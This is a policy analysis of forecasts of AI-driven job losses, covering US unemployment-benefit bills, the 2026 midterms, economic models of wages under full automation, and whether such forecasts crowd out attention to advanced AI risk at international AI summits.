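In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden introduced the most detailed of the safety-net proposals. The bill would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of worker, and let people collect benefits for 52 weeks instead of 26 once the unemployment rate reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Wyden justified the bill by citing the "looming fear of AI job losses" rather than an estimate of those losses.

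American unemployment was 4.4% in December 2025. Goldman's forecast of less than one extra point would take it to about 5.4% at most. On that forecast, AI alone would not push unemployment to the 8.5% threshold for the longer benefits. They would start only in a severe recession, or if something like Amodei's prediction came true. The minimum standards and wider coverage would help displaced workers in any case.

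These proposals match the advice of the ILO and the IMF, but that is weak evidence of influence, because politicians of both parties propose training whenever jobs disappear. The CHRO Association's *Senate Spotlights AI Regulation* reports that Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the same committee, also called for training in the week that Sanders's staff published the 97 million estimate. Stronger evidence would be a bill built around a forecast, such as a training fund sized to cover Goldman's 15 million, but none of these bills appears to work that way. In California, a federation of trade unions sponsored the new disclosure law, and union pressure explains it better than any bank's estimate does.

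The forecasts may still have had an indirect effect, by keeping job losses in the news until politicians felt obliged to respond. This effect is hard to separate from that of the layoffs themselves and of warnings by the heads of AI companies.

### Job losses in the 2026 midterms

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) described the November 2026 elections as the first test of how voters felt about the AI race. Campaigns spent heavily on the subject. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements on holding the industry to account (*The AI Election*, 2026). It had found two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024.

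These advertisements most often linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to political favours for donors, and job losses were not their main theme. Others called for pauses on data centres, warned of AI's dangers, or promised to protect children. Curi's *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* describes a $4 million campaign in four closely fought districts, which attacked Republicans for voting to block state regulation of AI. The group behind the campaign chose that message after polls showed that the issue worried voters more than data centres did. The polls also showed support for holding AI companies liable for harm and making data centres pay their own utility costs.

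One likely reason is that voters can see an electricity bill, while AI's effect on employment is still too small for most of them to have noticed. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates of both parties did campaign on job losses, alongside utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

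Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. In August 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis predicted in *US Congressional Investigations Ahead of the 2026 Midterm Elections* that Congress would stay interested in AI's effects on the workforce whoever won, but it listed these effects among about ten topics, including children's safety, privacy and surveillance. WilmerHale, another law firm, now expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

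Changes in the committees may matter more to the reporting and benefits bills than the campaign did. The majority party normally makes its senior member on each committee the chair, so a Democratic majority would put Sanders in charge of the HELP Committee, which has the Senate version of the layoff-reporting bill. Wyden would chair the Finance Committee and could schedule hearings on unemployment insurance. Either bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

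## Whether the forecasts draw attention to advanced AI risk or away from it

American lawmakers have mostly responded to the forecasts by proposing training, benefits and better data. Those remedies suit a technology that changes work about as much as computers did. They would do little about advanced AI risk, meaning severe harm from systems that match or exceed people at most tasks, whether through loss of control or misuse. The forecasts could draw attention away from that risk by presenting AI as an ordinary technology, or towards it by showing concretely how powerful AI is.

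### What the base cases leave out

Most of the forecasts rest on assumptions that would fail if AI became highly capable. They assume that AI's abilities stay close to what they were when analysts rated them, in 2024 for McKinsey and early 2025 for the ILO. They spread adoption over years, ten in Goldman's case. They also either leave out whether displaced workers find new jobs or assume that nearly all of them do. On the Goldman Sachs podcast, Briggs compared the coming displacement to that of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

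Suppose AI takes over a bookkeeping clerk's job and she retrains as a payroll officer. In Goldman's forecast, she loses one job and finds another. But if the same AI can also run the payroll, and do whatever job she tries next, for less than she needs to live on, she can't find work that supports her.

A base case is the outcome a forecaster thinks most likely, so leaving human-level AI out of it is not necessarily a mistake. But forecasters seldom publish anything for readers who expect such AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many disagreements among economists stem from different views on whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable tasks more cheaply than people.

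### Wages when machines can do every task

A few economists have modelled that case. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. It breaks work into pieces much smaller than O*NET's tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. The paper ranks these pieces by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot. As computing improves, a threshold moves up the ranking. Machines or people can do the pieces below it, but only people can do those above it.

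Briggs points out that most of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But Korinek and Suh's approach implies that new occupations recombine old pieces of work. For example, a prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what output is wanted, writes a request, reads the answer and judges it. People did all of those things before generative AI. On this view, once machines can do every piece of work, they can do any job that combines them.

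The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula and starting values to an economy in which automation spreads. Output, wages and capital (machines, buildings and computers) start at 100.

| Tasks that machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 100 | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 100 | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 100% | 100 | 131 | 36 | 18% |
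| 80% | 200 | 214 | 119 | 37% |
| 100% | 200 | 239 | 36 | 10% |

Wages fall long before machines can do everything, because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that only people can do. When there are more workers than those tasks need, some have to do work that machines also do, and competition then holds everyone's wage down to what a machine would earn. Investment pushes wages up while some tasks still need people, because more machines make those tasks more valuable. Doubling the capital raises the wage from 44 to 119 when 80% of tasks are automated, but no amount of capital raises it above 36 when every task is automated.

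Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Rise for ever | About 2% a year |
| Bout of automation | Fast at first, then slow | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | Not given |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse | 18% a year in the long run |
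| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | 18% a year in the long run |

The 18% follows from the values they chose for productivity and saving, so it is more an illustration than a forecast. The order of events matters more. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages grow for the first few years, so the mild employment data of 2026 are consistent with both business as usual and a later collapse.

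Korinek and Suh also find that wages can keep growing even when full automation is possible, if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. But when scarce land or minerals limit how much capital the economy can build up, wages eventually fall even if some tasks always need a person.

### Restrepo's more hopeful version

The conclusion of Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, sounds much milder. He too assumes that AI could do all work given enough computing power, but computing power is scarce, so using it for one kind of work leaves less for others. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary. Machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work,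 though people may still do some of it alongside them. People may keep some supplementary work permanently, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

In both kinds of work, a worker's wage cannot exceed the cost of replacing her with computing power. If software could do an hour of the clerk's work for $5 of computing, her employer would have no reason to pay her $6. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing power while wages do not, so workers' share of income falls towards zero. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes predictions this specific possible.

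Restrepo also proves that total wages end up higher than before AGI, but he compares them with wages in an economy that has no computing power at all. His result is therefore compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, where the wage under full automation (36 in the table) is exactly what people would earn if they worked without any machines. Workers could lose almost two-thirds of today's wage without contradicting Restrepo's theorem. He proves the theorem by imagining a group of workers who withdraw into a zone without AI and carry on as before. He acknowledges that this fails if they need land or energy that AI companies also want, but he expects the loss to be limited.

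By his figures, the end state seems some way off. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all existing computers. At the average rate of growth since 2007, closing that gap would take 25 years or more. The end state could come much sooner, since the computing power behind leading AI systems has grown far faster than the total, and office work may need only a fraction of a brain's capacity.

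Neither model predicts unemployment, because both assume that pay falls until everyone has work. In a real economy, minimum wages and benefits limit how far pay can fall, and once pay reached that limit, the same forces would cause job losses.

The press found reassurance in Restrepo's paper. Fortune (2026) reported that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to bother replacing. Restrepo himself wrote that much of today's work "may never be automated", and his finding about workers' share of income holds whether or not it is. (He has also sat on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic since May 2025, which he discloses.)

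### Why losing work could mean losing control

If workers' share of income fell towards zero, people would lose more than their pay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loss could end in an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system rebelled and AI abilities improved only gradually.

They start by asking why economies and governments serve people at all. In their view, this is partly because people control them deliberately, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy, but more because economies and governments depend on people. Labour earns about 60% of American national income, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending, so firms have to make what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has pushed even harsh regimes to educate their citizens and give them some rights.

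If AI did the work, states and companies would no longer depend on people's labour. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but no longer decide much, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. They warn that in the relative case economic growth could look excellent while people lost influence.

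Job forecasts would miss this, because they count displaced workers and seldom report workers' share of income. In the table above, that share falls from 66% to 46% before machines can do three-quarters of tasks, though everyone still has a job.

There are good objections. While voters still had power, they could tax AI companies and share out the money, and Restrepo proposes treating computing power as a public resource for this purpose. Dependence on workers also can't be the only thing that keeps governments honest, since Norway has stayed democratic on large oil revenues, though it was a democracy before it found the oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence erodes. That assumption is weak, because a society with mass unemployment might stop investing in AI or forbid it. Kulveit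 and colleagues would answer that pressure from competitors makes stopping hard, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of human influence.

The *International AI Safety Report* is more cautious. Its first edition (2025) placed labour among "systemic risks", meaning harms to society that go beyond what a single model can do, and expected "profound" effects on jobs if AI outperformed people at many complex tasks. The 2026 edition keeps labour in that group and discusses loss of control separately. It also repeats the IMF's figures of 60% of jobs exposed in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, describing these as jobs whose tasks AI could perform or complement. The IMF's measure only ranks occupations against one another, so the main international assessment of AI risk now uses a bank-style headline number with a changed meaning.

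The 2026 edition describes another connection between jobs and loss of control. Its experts say the danger depends partly on where companies deploy a system, which channels it can act through and what it has permission to do. A chatbot that answers an accountant's questions can do little harm, but a system that replaces a clerk needs access to the bank account and permission to make payments. Forecasts of how fast firms will hand over jobs to AI are therefore also rough forecasts of how much authority AI systems will hold, although no forecaster presents them that way.

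### Amodei's warning and the banks' numbers

The most quoted warning about jobs came from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, rather than from a bank or university. If unemployment rose from 4.4% to the 10–20% he predicted within five years, roughly 9 million to 26 million more Americans would be out of work. In January 2026 Goldman's economists expected a peak increase of about one million.

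While politicians adopted Amodei's figure, Goldman's economists argued against such warnings. They titled their January paper "How Concerned Should We Be About a Job Apocalypse?", and Edwards reported its answer with a headline describing them as "pleasantly surprised". In June the bank's podcast opened with predictions from "prominent technologists", and Briggs said that such commentators ignored job creation.

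The academics on the podcast also doubted the warnings. Acemoglu expected nothing close to the scale some people predict. Thompson said AI could reach workers like a wave that knocks them over without warning or like a rising tide they can see coming. He had found mostly tides in his research, but added that a tide can also rise fast.

Much of the disagreement is about that speed. Briggs expects a productivity gain of 15%, and by his ratio each 1% gain raises unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points. If the whole gain arrived within two years instead of ten, unemployment would rise by 4.5 to 6 points, to about 9–10%, the bottom of Amodei's range. Reaching the upper half of the range would take a larger gain or displaced workers failing to find new jobs.

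Amodei, like the bank, has an interest in the matter. A warning that a product could replace millions of workers advertises the product, though it also invites regulation.

### Three views of the effect on attention

People who worry about advanced AI have reason to think that the forecasts distract from it. An official who reads that AI will displace 9% of workers over ten years, about as many as in an earlier wave of change, can respond with familiar measures such as funding courses and extending benefits. She has no reason to ask whether AI systems can deceive the people who test them, because the forecast describes a world in which that question hardly matters. The precise figures add to the distraction, since nobody can give an equally firm percentage for the risk of losing control of AI. The White House economists' paper of January 2026, which set aside AI that could do every human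 task, fits this account.

One can also argue that the forecasts draw attention to advanced AI risk. Few voters have thought about a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, but nearly all of them know what losing a job means. Someone who accepts that a machine could soon do an accountant's work has accepted that it could plan, use software and act on its own, and those are most of the premises of the argument about loss of control. Politicians' use of Amodei's figure gives this some support, because it brought a prediction about very capable AI into the Senate. But the resulting bill would count layoffs and contains nothing about testing for dangerous abilities, so concern about jobs did not lead to concern about control, at least in that case.

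A third view is that the two concerns do not compete, because a person or a government can attend to both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues further that present harms can make existential risks worse. If so, weakened institutions would cope less well with a dangerous AI system, and work on present harms would also reduce the later danger. The overlap is larger still in Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which the catastrophe begins with job loss.

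### What an experiment can show

Researchers have tested the reverse question, whether talk of existential risk reduces concern about present harms. Critics have said for years that it does. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, members of the UK House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers.

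Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. One group of participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely and how serious each would be.

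The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. The evidence for estimates marked uncertain was too weak to rely on once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12, uncertain |
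| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36, uncertain | No clear effect |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42, borderline | No clear effect |

Only the fall in May in the rated impact of immediate harms supports the complaint, and it did not recur a month later. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and job losses were among the harms that worried them most.

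The experiment is good evidence that reading about one danger does not make people dismiss another, but it is weaker evidence about attention. Participants read a handful of headlines and then immediately rated each danger on its own scale, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about the rest, whereas a minister with one hour for AI has to choose which dangers to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can hide documented harms.

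The researchers have posted their data, and the responses of the group that read about immediate harms could help show whether job forecasts draw attention to advanced AI risk or away from it. The comparison would be imperfect, because headlines about harm alarm people while most bank forecasts reassure them. A better experiment would show some participants Goldman's forecast and others Amodei's, then ask both groups how much they support testing AI systems for dangerous abilities.

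### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Official agendas, unlike survey scales, have limited room, and three international AI summits provide a rough record of them. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, France hosted one in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted one in New Delhi in February 2026.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named problems of control among the causes. The statement for the Paris AI Action Summit, which the Council of the European Union published as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), had a different emphasis. The summit's priorities included AI that "positively shapes the future of work". The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) had seven themes, including human capital, science and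 economic growth.

| Summit | Severe harm from advanced AI | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Catastrophic harm, deliberate or unintentional | Employment is one of several areas where AI is in use and poses risks |
| Paris, 2025 | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities | A priority of its own, framed as an opportunity |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Security matters, with "industry-led voluntary measures" | Training and reskilling, under human capital |

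Attention to severe harm from AI shrank as attention to jobs grew, as one would expect if the job forecasts were crowding it out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a useful way to check whether they were. It tests the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by checking whether each supposed effect happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it distracts from anything. It finds, for example, that ChatGPT's success explains the surge of investment in AI more simply than talk of extinction does.

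Timing and citations also weaken the case that the forecasts drew attention away from advanced AI risk. Attention did shift, but the timing is wrong for the forecasts to have caused it. Goldman published its 300 million figure seven months before Bletchley, and the governments there still wrote about catastrophe. Neither the Bletchley nor the New Delhi declaration cites a jobs forecast.

The host countries' interests explain more of the summits' change of subject than the job forecasts do. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak was pressing other countries to accept the words "catastrophic harm" before the British summit began. France gave the future of work its own track, and the track's members set out to connect observatories that measure AI's effect on jobs. India wanted to be a counterweight to the United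 States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), which describes a move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. A country that hopes to build and sell the technology has reasons to prefer discussing AI's benefits, with or without forecasts like Goldman's.

The number of signatories also grew, from 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley to 89 countries and organisations in New Delhi, and a text with so many signatories tends to be mild. The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi. A critic of the New Delhi text told the news agency AFP that this showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved", as Khaleej Times reported in *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

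The 2026 safety report, by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out two weeks before the summit. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), its findings would inform the summit. Delegates had access to a long discussion of loss of control when they settled on voluntary measures, so ignorance of the risks does not explain the omission.

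Leading AI companies made one promise about jobs at New Delhi, agreeing to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, partly to help governments understand the effect on work (Fortune, 2026). If they keep it, the data could also show how much authority businesses are giving AI to act independently, which matters for human control of AI as well as for employment. At the summits, the forecasts probably only gave hosts who already wanted to discuss growth and skills a respectable reason to do so.
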